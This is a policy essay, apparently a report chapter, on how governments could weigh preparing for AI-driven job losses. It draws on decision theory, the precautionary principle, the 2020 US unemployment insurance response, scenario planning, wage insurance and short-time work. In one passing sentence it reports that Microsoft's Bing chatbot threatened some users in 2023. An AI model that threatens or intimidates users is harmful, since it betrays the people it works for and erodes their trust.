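The British academic David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive, as when planners try to add a railway to a city designed for cars.

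Critics of the July statement emphasize that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, while supporters of steering emphasize that the technology is hard to change later. Collingridge, who described this dilemma, advised making decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong, which favours the less expensive levels of preparation. Finding out about the effects sooner also helps, because changing course is still easy then.

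A government that demands too much evidence before acting can slow its own learning. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument about AI regulation in general. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. If a government refuses to require disclosure until it has evidence of harm, it may never get that evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help people identify and study the risks.

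They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but the option value of waiting doesn't depend on who argues for it. Their point about disclosure is stronger, because it concerns whether anyone would learn anything by waiting.

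*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models when it is worth paying to learn how to use AI before adopting it fully. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and he discloses that the themes he discusses could affect the value of his investments. In his model, a company can install a full AI system now, wait until the next period to see how good AI has become, or run a pilot, a small trial that earns nothing but teaches the company how to use the technology.

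In the model, the value of AI to a company is the company's skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's quality. Today's quality is 1, the company's skill is 0.8, and a full system costs 2. A company that waits will install the system only if quality rises above 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's skill to 1.2, so installing becomes worthwhile once quality passes about 1.67. If people expect quality to reach about 1.8, a company that has run the pilot will probably install the system, while one that has waited probably won't.

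A company that installs now earns money at once, but its system may be unable to use all of the later improvements. Tewari calculates what each choice is worth in several cases:

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of the improvement an early system can use | Install now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
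| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

A pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. If the expected quality is 1.8, the learning is worth about 0.22, nearly twice the cost of the pilot. If the expected quality is 1.4, it is worth about 0.02 and the pilot wastes money. More uncertainty about AI's progress makes both piloting and waiting more valuable, because the company can decide not to install if AI improves less than expected. The value of installing now stays the same, because the good and bad surprises cancel out.

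These numbers are Tewari's illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The model also assumes that a company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and leaves out competitors who might take its customers while it experiments. Still, the rule for judging a pilot also applies to governments. Very little of what a state learned from a trial course in this year's office software would still be useful in 2029. Learning how to locate laid-off workers and pay 10,000 of them within a week would remain useful however AI develops, although a trial run at 4% unemployment can't fully show how the system would perform at 10%.

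Tewari's model may also help explain why the jobs data show little disruption so far. If many companies are running pilots and putting off full installation until AI stops improving so fast, employment would stay fairly steady for now and could change quickly once they commit. This is speculation, and the data would look the same if companies never got past the pilot stage. But it is one way the harm could arrive faster than we would expect from the data so far.

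### Reacting in real time: unemployment insurance in 2020

In spring 2020 the United States tried to "react in real time" to a huge loss of jobs. Unemployment rose from 4.4% to 14.8% in one month as the pandemic closed businesses. On 26 March the Labor Department reported that more than 3 million people had claimed unemployment benefits in one week. The next day Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three new benefit programmes, and within two days 53 of the 59 states and territories had signed up to run them.

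Congress could hardly have been quicker, but the payments took longer. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the average time from the passing of the law to a state's first payment:

| Programme | Average wait for first payment |
|---|---|
| An extra $600 a week for everyone on unemployment benefits | 25 days |
| Benefits for people the normal system excludes, such as the self-employed | 38 days |
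| Thirteen more weeks for people who had used up their benefits | 50 days |

The fastest state took 3 days to make its first payment and the slowest took 111. Many people waited much longer for theirs. States are normally expected to pay 87% of new claimants within 21 days. None of the twelve states that the auditors examined closely could show that it had met this standard for the newly eligible workers. *What did and didn’t work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic* (Boesch, Lim and Nunn, 2021) reports that Ohio was still paying only 34% of new claimants on time in May 2021, more than a year later, while Rhode Island was paying 96% on time.

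A late payment helps less than one of the same size that arrives on time. According to the JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, people who faced a substantial delay cut their spending by 20%, while people receiving benefits raised theirs by 10%. Gelman, Orlando and Patki, in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, find that people cut their spending by about half of the income they lost while waiting, then shifted their spending towards large purchases when the money came in one lump. The auditors cite a news report of a man who had lost his home and car by the time his benefits came.

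The old computers also limited what Congress could do. Many economists wanted to replace a fixed share of each worker's pay, but state systems couldn't make the calculation, so Congress chose a flat $600 a week. A worker who had earned $250 a week and received half of it in ordinary benefits now got $725, nearly three times the old wage. Someone who had earned $2,500 a week and received a fifth of it got $1,100, less than half. These problems were foreseeable, since in 2017 nearly four in five state agencies had described their computer systems as "barely functional" or in need of improvement, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs*.

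Speed also made the programmes easier to defraud. The federal government told agencies to put speed first, and 40% of the states that answered the auditors skipped required checks, such as comparing claims with employers' lists of new hires. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11–15% of all benefits paid. The Labor Department thinks this is too high. By May 2023 states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments of all kinds, including honest mistakes, and had recovered $6.8 billion, about 12%.

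If new systems for the fifty states had cost the $2.5 billion assumed earlier, they would have paid for themselves by preventing one-fortieth of the fraud in GAO's lowest estimate. But better computers would have solved only part of the problem. States that had finished modernising paid the newly eligible workers 8 days sooner, on average, than states still planning to modernise, and paid the thirteen extra weeks 15 days sooner, but they paid the $600 no faster. According to Boesch and colleagues, some earlier modernisation projects had made service worse at first. Criminals particularly targeted the programme for excluded workers, where policy rather than old software let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. States also had too few staff. The twelve that the auditors examined had an average of 816 people working on unemployment insurance before the law, and nearly 3,000, including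 contractors, by the end of July.

People who favour waiting can still call 2020 a success, because Congress supported household incomes without a plan ready. US unemployment payments rose from less than $50 billion in the first quarter to more than $1 trillion in the second, at annual rates. Together with direct payments to households, they raised total personal income while millions of people were losing their jobs. Any government that could do this again in an upheaval would prevent a great deal of hardship.

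Congress's quick response to the pandemic in March 2020 would be harder to repeat for AI. People knew within days that something terrible had happened and why, and most expected it to end. An AI upheaval might begin with cancelled vacancies and a dispute over whether interest rates were the cause, so Congress could take years to reach the point it reached in two weeks in 2020.

A slow upheaval would strain unemployment offices much less than a fast one. Americans filed 11 million new claims in 2019, or about 210,000 a week. If 10 million people lost their jobs evenly between now and May 2030, they would add about 55,000 claims a week, an increase of roughly a quarter. Even old systems could probably manage that with more staff. If the same 10 million lost their jobs in three months, they would add about 770,000 claims a week, and the offices would again fall behind.

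Processing claims wouldn't be the only problem, because graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. In 2019 only about 28% of unemployed people were receiving benefits at any given time. In 2020 Congress created a programme that could cover these graduates, but it took 38 days on average to start, criminals targeted it, and it expired in September 2021. If AI mainly stops young people from being hired, they would need this programme, and Congress would have to pass it again.

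## The argument that too little preparation costs more than too much

Fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes cost the United States far more than new benefit systems would have. Cases like this persuade many people that it is better to prepare too much than too little for a harm that may not come. The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, compares AI to a hurricane that may miss your city or destroy it. If people prepare and the sceptics turn out to be right, he writes, "well, so what?" The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* makes the same case about jobs. It doesn't predict mass job losses, but argues that if losses turn out to be mild, stronger social protection "will serve Europe well regardless".

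Applied to the upheaval, the argument has three premises:

1. The upheaval might come, and nobody can rule it out.
2. If it comes and the government hasn't prepared, the losses will be very large.
3. If the government prepares and the upheaval doesn't come, the losses will be small, because most of what it bought will still be useful.

Therefore, the government should prepare now.

Sarma and colleagues compare preparing too little with preparing too much for AI in general. If AI that transforms society arrives in the early 2030s and the United States isn't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators might flounder, and better-organised countries might pull ahead. If the United States does prepare and that AI doesn't arrive until 2050, the country will have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring that it would have wanted anyway.

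Money spent on a speculative danger, however, isn't available for present ones. Early regulation can burden start-ups more than large companies, shut out open-source developers and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that go unpursued as a result. People tend to overlook these losses because they are spread thinly and arrive late, while the harms of being unprepared are vivid and easy to blame on someone. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing too much rather than too little can also justify almost any amount of spending, because one more precaution might always prevent some catastrophe.

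Each side is right about a different kind of preparation. The third premise is true of a benefit system that people will need in the next recession anyway, but not of a law that slows AI down, since nobody gets back the output lost in the meantime. Whether the point about vividness applies depends on the kind of harm. Managers overspent on the Y2K bug because they feared blame, but an upheaval that began with cancelled vacancies would be neither vivid nor easy to blame on anyone.

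Sarma and colleagues add a reason to prepare that should appeal to people enthusiastic about AI. They argue that the public will keep supporting AI development only if governments can credibly promise to manage the disruption. If that is right, a government that neglects displaced workers also risks losing the benefits of AI.

### Why unequal costs don't settle the matter

In the invented figures used to explain the value of waiting, a government that waits can, in hindsight, have made a $300 billion mistake, compared with $100 billion for one that commits fully now.

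If doing too little is n times as bad as doing too much, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm is above 1 ÷ (n + 1). At a ratio of three to one, committing to preparations is therefore better than waiting only if the chance of an upheaval is above 25%. At 99 to one, the threshold is 1%. A higher ratio justifies precautions against less likely harms, but the likelihood still matters.

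Since people can't agree on the probability of an upheaval, some decision theorists have looked for rules that don't need one. Two of the best known use only the costs. The table repeats the earlier costs and adds the regret for each of the three choices, which is how much more it cost than the best choice would have, given what happened. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Cost if the upheaval comes | Cost if it doesn't | Regret if it comes | Regret if it doesn't |
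|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 400 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Prepare cheaply | 160 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Commit now | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 400, 160 and 100, so under this rule the government should commit now.

The smallest-maximum-regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets for the three options are 300, 60 and 100, so under this rule the government should prepare cheaply.

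Comparing average costs gives the same answer as the regret rule if the chance of an upheaval is between 4% and 60%. Outside that range the regret rule goes wrong because it doesn't depend on probability. Following it would mean spending the $10 billion even if the chance of an upheaval were one in a million.

Another, stranger defect of the regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes a government fund that buys shares in AI companies. If AI disappoints, the fund loses $300 billion. If the upheaval comes, the shares rise so much that the total cost to the country is only $20 billion. The fund's largest regret is $300 billion, so the rule rejects it. But $20 billion is now the lowest possible cost in an upheaval, which raises the largest regret from preparing to $140 billion. The largest regret from committing is still $100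 billion, so the rule now recommends committing.

Another approach is to treat every outcome as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. At a 50% chance of an upheaval, waiting costs an average of $200 billion, preparing $85 billion and committing $100 billion, so preparing is cheapest. But the result changes if we list a fast upheaval and a slow one separately, and waiting costs only $160 billion in the slow one. With three equally likely outcomes, waiting averages about $187 billion, preparing $110 billion and committing $100 billion. Committing is now cheapest, although we have learned only that an upheaval could be fast or slow.

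It seems better to use a range of probabilities where people can agree on one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* discusses ambiguity aversion, the idea that someone who can't settle on a probability should decide as if the unfavourable probabilities were true. If the government thinks the chance of an upheaval is somewhere between 2% and 40%, it would compare the choices at 40%. At that probability, waiting costs an average of $160 billion, committing $100 billion and preparing cheaply $70 billion, so it would prepare cheaply.

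### When to plan around the worst case

Some situations do call for the worst-case rule. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should choose B.

Gardiner takes three conditions for using the rule from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about the gains they give up, and the other options could have an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

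Sunstein objects that the second condition makes the rule almost trivial. If people can remove a danger by giving up almost nothing, they don't need a theory to justify doing so. Policy disputes arise when they would have to give up a lot. Better labour statistics might meet Gardiner's conditions, since few people would miss $50 million of federal spending. Committing $100 billion or slowing AI down would not, because people care a great deal about what that money or technology could do for them. In Amodei's 2025 scenario, for example, AI cures cancer but also leaves a fifth of people without jobs.

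Including a worse possible outcome can also reverse the rule's result. Suppose the full response could fail completely, perhaps because it taught the wrong skills. Committing to it could then cost $500 billion, the $100 billion spent plus the whole $400 billion loss. The cheap preparations could fail in the same way and cost $510 billion. Waiting would then have the lowest worst-case cost, so the rule would favor doing nothing.

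The rule's biggest problem is that it applies to every catastrophe at once. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and can remove each one at a high price. Under the rule, it should pay to remove them all. At $100 billion each, removing 20 would cost $2 trillion, and removing 300 would cost as much as a $30 trillion economy produces in a year. The society might then have no money left to prevent harms that are less than catastrophic but 90% likely.

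Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if people end up taking too many, "well, so be it". He includes AI among his examples, but he is thinking of dangers as grave as human extinction. A job upheaval would ruin many lives but would not be as grave, so his concession is weaker support for spending heavily to prepare for one.

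People who urge governments to prepare for the worst often mean something much milder than the worst-case rule. Wiltshire and Chang, in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, call mass unemployment unlikely but "not inconceivable". They want Australia's government to analyse scenarios and identify options, such as unemployment insurance or letting people draw on their pension savings early. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, say that American leaders foresaw many of the trends behind the September 2001 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes of those trends. A government can plan for the worst case for a few million dollars, and needs to spend the $100 billion only if it acts as though the worst case were certain.

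### Precautions have risks too

The precautionary principle applies "better safe than sorry" to government policy. Under its weak version, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Basharzad's rule that governments should do nothing about AI until there is clear evidence of widespread harm conflicts with the spirit of even this version.

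In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle and compares it to wearing a seatbelt. He objects to the strong version, which requires governments to regulate any plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because precautions create risks of their own.

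Precautions can take away benefits, replace one danger with another, or make people poorer. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Around 2001, American officials considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost $200 million a year and save between six and just over 100 lives. Richer people tend to be healthier, and researchers have estimated that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs. By those estimates, the arsenic rule would cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimates, but anyone who insists on regulating every plausible risk has to count the risks of regulation too.

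A law that slowed the adoption of AI could delay medical discoveries and make legal help more expensive. It could also push companies to move office work to countries without such a law, and the workers it was meant to protect would lose their jobs anyway.

Defenders of the principle usually reply that a threat counts only if it meets some minimum level of plausibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster traces this requirement through several authors. It excludes fanciful catastrophes but doesn't answer Sunstein, because delayed medicines and extra coal smoke are plausible threats.

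The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He says a precautionary rule has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. The rule must also be consistent, so that it never advises against the precaution it recommends, and efficient, so that it favours cheaper precautions.

Suppose a rule requires governments to restrict any technology that could plausibly destroy millions of jobs. If restricting AI could also plausibly destroy millions of jobs, by driving companies abroad, the rule fails the consistency test. A rule requiring governments to improve their benefit systems passes, because better systems are very unlikely to cause mass unemployment. If they would protect people about as well as the $170 billion of investment accounts, they are the more efficient choice.

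This largely answers the charge of paralysis, but it depends on knowing which harms are bad enough to count. Neil Manson, reviewing *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that Steel treats climate change as potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. Yet Steel doesn't treat a carbon tax as catastrophic, although it might reduce world output by 1–3.5% by 2050. Manson asks how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. The same problem would arise with jobs. Someone who sees 10 million lost jobs as a catastrophe and slower growth as an inconvenience would restrict AI, while someone who thinks slower growth leads to deaths would not.

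### Paying for several precautions at once

Even with known probabilities, comparing the cost and benefit of each precaution separately can give the wrong answer. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) give a simple example in *Averting Catastrophes*. A society consumes 100 today and expects to consume 100 later. Two catastrophes are certain to happen before then unless the society averts them, and each would halve its later consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later.

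The welfare formula gives losses more weight when people are already poor. The score is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), with consumption written as a fraction of 100, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

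If the society has averted neither catastrophe, averting either one is worth up to 40% of consumption. Each would cost 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But averting one leaves the society less poor later, so preventing a further loss matters less. Averting the second is then worth only 33% of remaining consumption, less than it costs, so the society should avert only one.

Martin and Pindyck also make rough estimates for seven real dangers: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Each is worth averting on its own, at a cost of 1–4% of consumption, but only some are worth averting when all seven are considered together. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should accept earthquakes and the climate catastrophe and avert the other five. If it is highly averse to risk, it should avert the climate catastrophe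 but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call some of these numbers speculative, so the particular list matters less than the fact that it changes with society's aversion to risk.

A government can safely judge a precaution by itself unless its precautions are large or numerous enough to affect how much society can consume. Spending $10 billion to prepare for an AI-driven upheaval would take 0.03% of a $30 trillion economy, so that decision can be made alone. Spending $100 billion would take only 0.3%, but thirty commitments of that size would take 10%. A government considering many commitments should compare the upheaval with pandemics, wars and climate change, and some dangers that look worth averting on their own will have to wait.

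### What a false alarm about AI could do

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner in a report for the European Environment Agency, examines 88 cases in which governments were said to have taken precautions against dangers that weren't real. It judges only four to be genuine false alarms, including the 1976 swine flu programme. In many of the others the risk was real or still in dispute. That is some reassurance about health and environmental regulation, but a false alarm about jobs could do most of its damage without any regulation, because people change their plans when they hear that a job is going to disappear.

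Carter Price (2026) of RAND, in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, describes two ways a shortage of essential workers could arise. Students may be unwilling to spend years and thousands of dollars learning skills that don't seem to lead to a stable career. Governments and employers that assume automation is imminent may let training programmes collapse.

His example is COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use. Programmers have considered it obsolete for decades, so introductory courses rarely teach it. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. (AI models can now write COBOL, so this particular shortage may matter less in future. But if AI could do all the essential work, the alarm would not be false.)

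A shortage caused this way could last much longer than the alarm. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members who each work for about 30 years, so it needs roughly 3,300 recruits a year. Training takes six years. If warnings about AI halve the number of new students from 2027 to 2029, about 5,000 fewer people will qualify between 2033 and 2035. If officials notice in 2033 and increase the intake by a fifth, the first extra recruits will qualify in 2039, and the gap won't close until about 2046. Medical schools would have taken a similar risk if they had followed Hinton's advice about radiologists.

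Individuals can also lose a lot by preparing too much. Suppose a student can become a lawyer and earn $100,000 a year if the career lasts, or $40,000 if AI takes over the work and she has to start again. Another career would pay $70,000 whatever AI does. Law pays more on average if the chance of losing the career is below 50%. If she gives Amodei's forecast a 40% chance of being right, and half of junior lawyers would lose their jobs if it were, her own risk is about 20%. Law would then pay $88,000 on average, so choosing the other career would cost her $18,000 a year. She might reasonably give up some income for security, but a frightening headline could lead her to give up far more than the risk justifies.

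A false alarm can even appear to confirm itself. If employers stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, young people's employment in those jobs falls before AI has replaced anyone, and payroll data would look much as they would at the start of a real upheaval. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity and list it among the weaknesses of AI forecasting.

Price wants governments to maintain a reserve of workers in critical occupations by paying for training and for ways to keep skills in use, even where AI has improved the work. Paying 5,000 people $20,000 a year to keep their skills current would cost $100 million a year, and if AI did take over the work reliably, most of that money would be wasted. But that is small compared with the cost of a shortage that takes more than a decade to repair, at least in occupations that people depend on in an emergency.

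Measuring, planning and improving benefit systems carry little risk of this kind. Adding a question to a Census Bureau survey, for example, is unlikely to make many students give up accounting. The risk is much greater when a college closes its accounting course or a firm stops taking trainees. In the terms of the earlier table, these decisions are closer to committing now, since they are expensive to reverse if the forecast is wrong. They are easy to mistake for caution because they save money. A college that isn't sure could run a smaller class and keep its teachers, so that it can expand again if employers still want accountants.

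## Preparing for a harm of unknown shape

A college that shrinks its accounting course without closing it accepts a small loss to avoid a large one, and it does not need to predict how many accountants employers will want. Governments can choose measures in the same way, by checking how each would do in several possible futures.

### Several futures instead of one forecast

Scenario planning means describing a few very different futures in some detail and asking how a plan would work out in each. Its best-known success was at Shell, where planners led by Pierre Wack wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-exporting countries forced up prices. Prices roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973, and by Wack's account Shell adapted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about what they would do.

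Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, apply the idea to the US federal budget. They describe four possible futures over the next 30 years but assign no probabilities, because doing so seems "exceedingly difficult". In the mildest, everyone's income rises in proportion. In the harshest, the gains go only to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, and the number of workers falls by 6%.

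A 6% loss is about 10 million people, roughly the size of Amodei's forecast on the assumptions used earlier. But Dynan and colleagues assume that the losses happen at a moderate pace. They note that if demand for a skill falls slowly, some workers retire and young people choose other fields, so firms lay off fewer people. Even in their harshest scenario, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, because many people stop looking for work.

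Scenarios can also lead a government to overestimate how much AI will help pay for its preparations. In the mildest scenario, federal debt in 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175% that official projections imply. But most of that improvement would come from benefits and public services falling behind other people's incomes, which voters may not accept.

The main weakness of scenario planning is that people test their plans only on the futures they have thought of. Productivity grows faster in all four scenarios here, so none of them includes a collapse in AI investment. A plan could do well in all four and still fail badly if investment collapsed.

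### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, set out a method that tests plans on far more futures than anyone could write by hand. It grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s on problems such as climate change and the move of communist countries to market economies. As Lempert and Popper describe it, people propose the plans and a computer searches for futures in which they fail. The method has five steps:

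1. List the candidate measures, the results they should achieve, and the important facts nobody knows.
2. Combine different values of the unknown facts into many futures, often thousands.
3. Calculate how well each measure does in every future, and its regret.
4. Look for what the futures in which a measure fails have in common.
5. Change the measure, or combine it with another, to deal with those conditions. Then test it again.

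A robust measure does acceptably well in every future considered, though it may be best in none. Analysts can test whether a measure is robust without agreeing on how likely each future is. They need probabilities only at the end, to judge whether the conditions that would make the measure fail are likely enough to worry about, which is a much easier question.

David Groves, Lempert and other RAND researchers used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, climate change reduced the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency learned from this what to monitor and which additions to the plan to consider, such as using water more efficiently.

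For jobs, five futures cover much of the disagreement:

- **Little change.** AI becomes an ordinary office tool, and the number of jobs changes no more than usual.
- **Entry-level squeeze.** Firms keep their experienced staff but hire far fewer young people.
- **Slow loss across occupations.** Office jobs disappear over 15 years, a few in each profession at a time.
- **Fast general loss.** Ten million office jobs disappear within two years.
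- **Collapse in AI investment.** AI earns less than investors hoped. Companies stop building data centres and cut staff, share prices fall, and households spend less.

Suppose the measure is ordinary unemployment insurance, which usually lasts up to 26 weeks. It supports people for their whole time out of work only if they lost a job and find another within 26 weeks. As an invented example, suppose 70% of people without work were laid off, and 80% of those laid off find jobs in time. If everyone who was laid off qualifies and claims, which is a generous assumption, the insurance supports 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of people without work for their whole time out of work.

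| Future | Laid off, as a share of people without work | Find a job within 26 weeks | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level squeeze | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Slow loss across occupations | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Fast general loss | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Collapse in AI investment | 100% | 60% | 60% |

If the government wants to cover at least half, the insurance meets that goal in two of these futures and misses it in the other two, for different reasons. Someone who disputes the percentages can vary each of the two shares from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, which gives 121 futures. Ordinary insurance meets the goal in 21 of them. Removing the 26-week limit raises that to 66, and so does keeping the limit but paying people who never had a job. With both changes, the insurance meets the goal in all 121.

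The exercise shows that the insurance has two separate weaknesses, and that fixing one leaves the other. The 100 failures don't mean that the insurance has an 83% chance of failing, because the 121 futures aren't equally likely. The exercise also leaves out cost, the main argument against fixing both weaknesses.

### Six measures in five futures

The table compares six measures that protect workers' incomes or help them find new work.

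| Measure | Little change | Entry-level squeeze | Slow loss | Fast general loss | Investment collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernised unemployment insurance | Helps in the next recession | Misses people who never had a job | Helps people between jobs | Vital at first, then runs out | Helps a lot |
| Wage insurance | Costs little, helps a few people | Misses people with no earlier wage | Helps a lot | Helps few, because there are few new jobs | Helps once hiring recovers |
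| Short-time work | Unused | No help to people firms don't hire | Delays moves that workers need to make | Buys some months | Helps firms whose customers will return |
| Retraining | Helps if the course suits employers | Helps if it leads to a vacancy | Helps some people | Few vacancies to train for | Courses for AI jobs lose their value |
| Aid to named occupations | Goes to people who don't need it | Works if the list is right | The list goes out of date | Too narrow | Probably names the wrong jobs |
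| A basic income now | Very expensive for little gain | Reaches young people without work | Goes mostly to people who have jobs | Reaches everyone quickly | Reaches everyone while tax revenue falls |

Unemployment insurance helps people keep spending until it ends. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied American bank records and found that household spending fell by about 6% when people began claiming benefits and by a further 12% when the benefits ran out. Most of these people knew the end date months ahead and still couldn't prepare for it. More people reach the limit in a slump, so the length of benefits matters a great deal then.

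**Wage insurance** has some of the best evidence behind it. The American scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost their jobs to imports until Congress let it expire in 2022. Participants normally had to train to receive longer unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive up to half the difference in pay for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog.

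Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in earnings at that age is probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned about $18,000 (roughly a quarter) more over the next four years. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the scheme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions, because a quicker return to work raises tax revenue and reduces spending on unemployment benefits.

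Critics feared that wage insurance would push people into bad jobs that they would be stuck in once the payments stopped. The four-year gain in earnings is evidence against this. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, also covers workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed, who couldn't get wage insurance at any age. The older workers in that group gained nothing. Their cumulative earnings were level with those of the younger workers for five quarters and about $14,000 behind after sixteen. So the gain doesn't happen to everyone at 50, although a gap that large in a comparison group also suggests that the figures are imprecise.

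The participants were mostly factory workers at a time when plenty of other jobs were available, so the study can't show how well the scheme would work if jobs disappeared quickly across the whole economy.

**Short-time work** lets a firm cut its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. In Germany the normal rate is 60% of lost take-home pay. Someone who takes home €2,000 a month and goes down to half-time earns €1,000 and receives another €600 from the government.

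In 2009 German output fell by more than 5%, yet unemployment rose by less than one percentage point. About 1.5 million people were on short-time work at the peak. Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn of the OECD estimate that the scheme saved over 200,000 jobs, and Tito Boeri and Herbert Bruecker estimate about 400,000. Their hours fell by roughly a third on average, so the government was subsidising the equivalent of about half a million full-time jobs, some of which firms would have kept anyway. Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt give other reasons for the small rise in unemployment: German firms had hired cautiously during the boom, and many employees had saved up overtime that they could take as paid time off.

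German factories needed their workers again in 2010, when export orders returned. If AI had taken over the work, the subsidy would only have delayed the layoffs. In Italy, Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that a similar scheme kept people employed while it lasted, but the effect disappeared when the payments stopped. The scheme also slowed the movement of workers from weak firms to stronger ones.

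There is still a case for using short-time work in a recession. Research that AI Frontiers cites suggests that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. If so, a year-long subsidy could spread the losses over a longer period, when displaced workers would have a better chance of finding other work.

Several large randomised trials have tested retraining. In a national trial in the late 1980s, women chosen by lottery to be offered training and job-search help earned about 10% more over the next 30 months than women who weren't chosen. Men gained about 5%, and young people gained nothing. In a later trial of federal job centres in 28 areas, people who could get money for training had earned no more after 30 months than people who received only counselling and job-search help. But some people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, so the trial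 may have missed some of the benefit.

Programmes that train people for particular employers do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four trials of such "sectoral" programmes and found that earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes select applicants carefully and take few, so the gains may not carry over to millions of people. Several also taught IT support or office skills, which AI may now make less valuable. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) suggests that wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. If so, wage insurance seems safer, because nobody has to guess which skills to teach.

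The one real advantage of aid to named occupations is that it can start early. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that help works better before a layoff than after the employer has filed the legally required notice, and most American programmes start after that notice. Helping people early requires a forecast of who will lose their jobs. The paper's index puts 84 of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area at moderate risk or higher by 2026. That is more than a third, so the index doesn't narrow the list much, and other exposure indexes would produce a different list.

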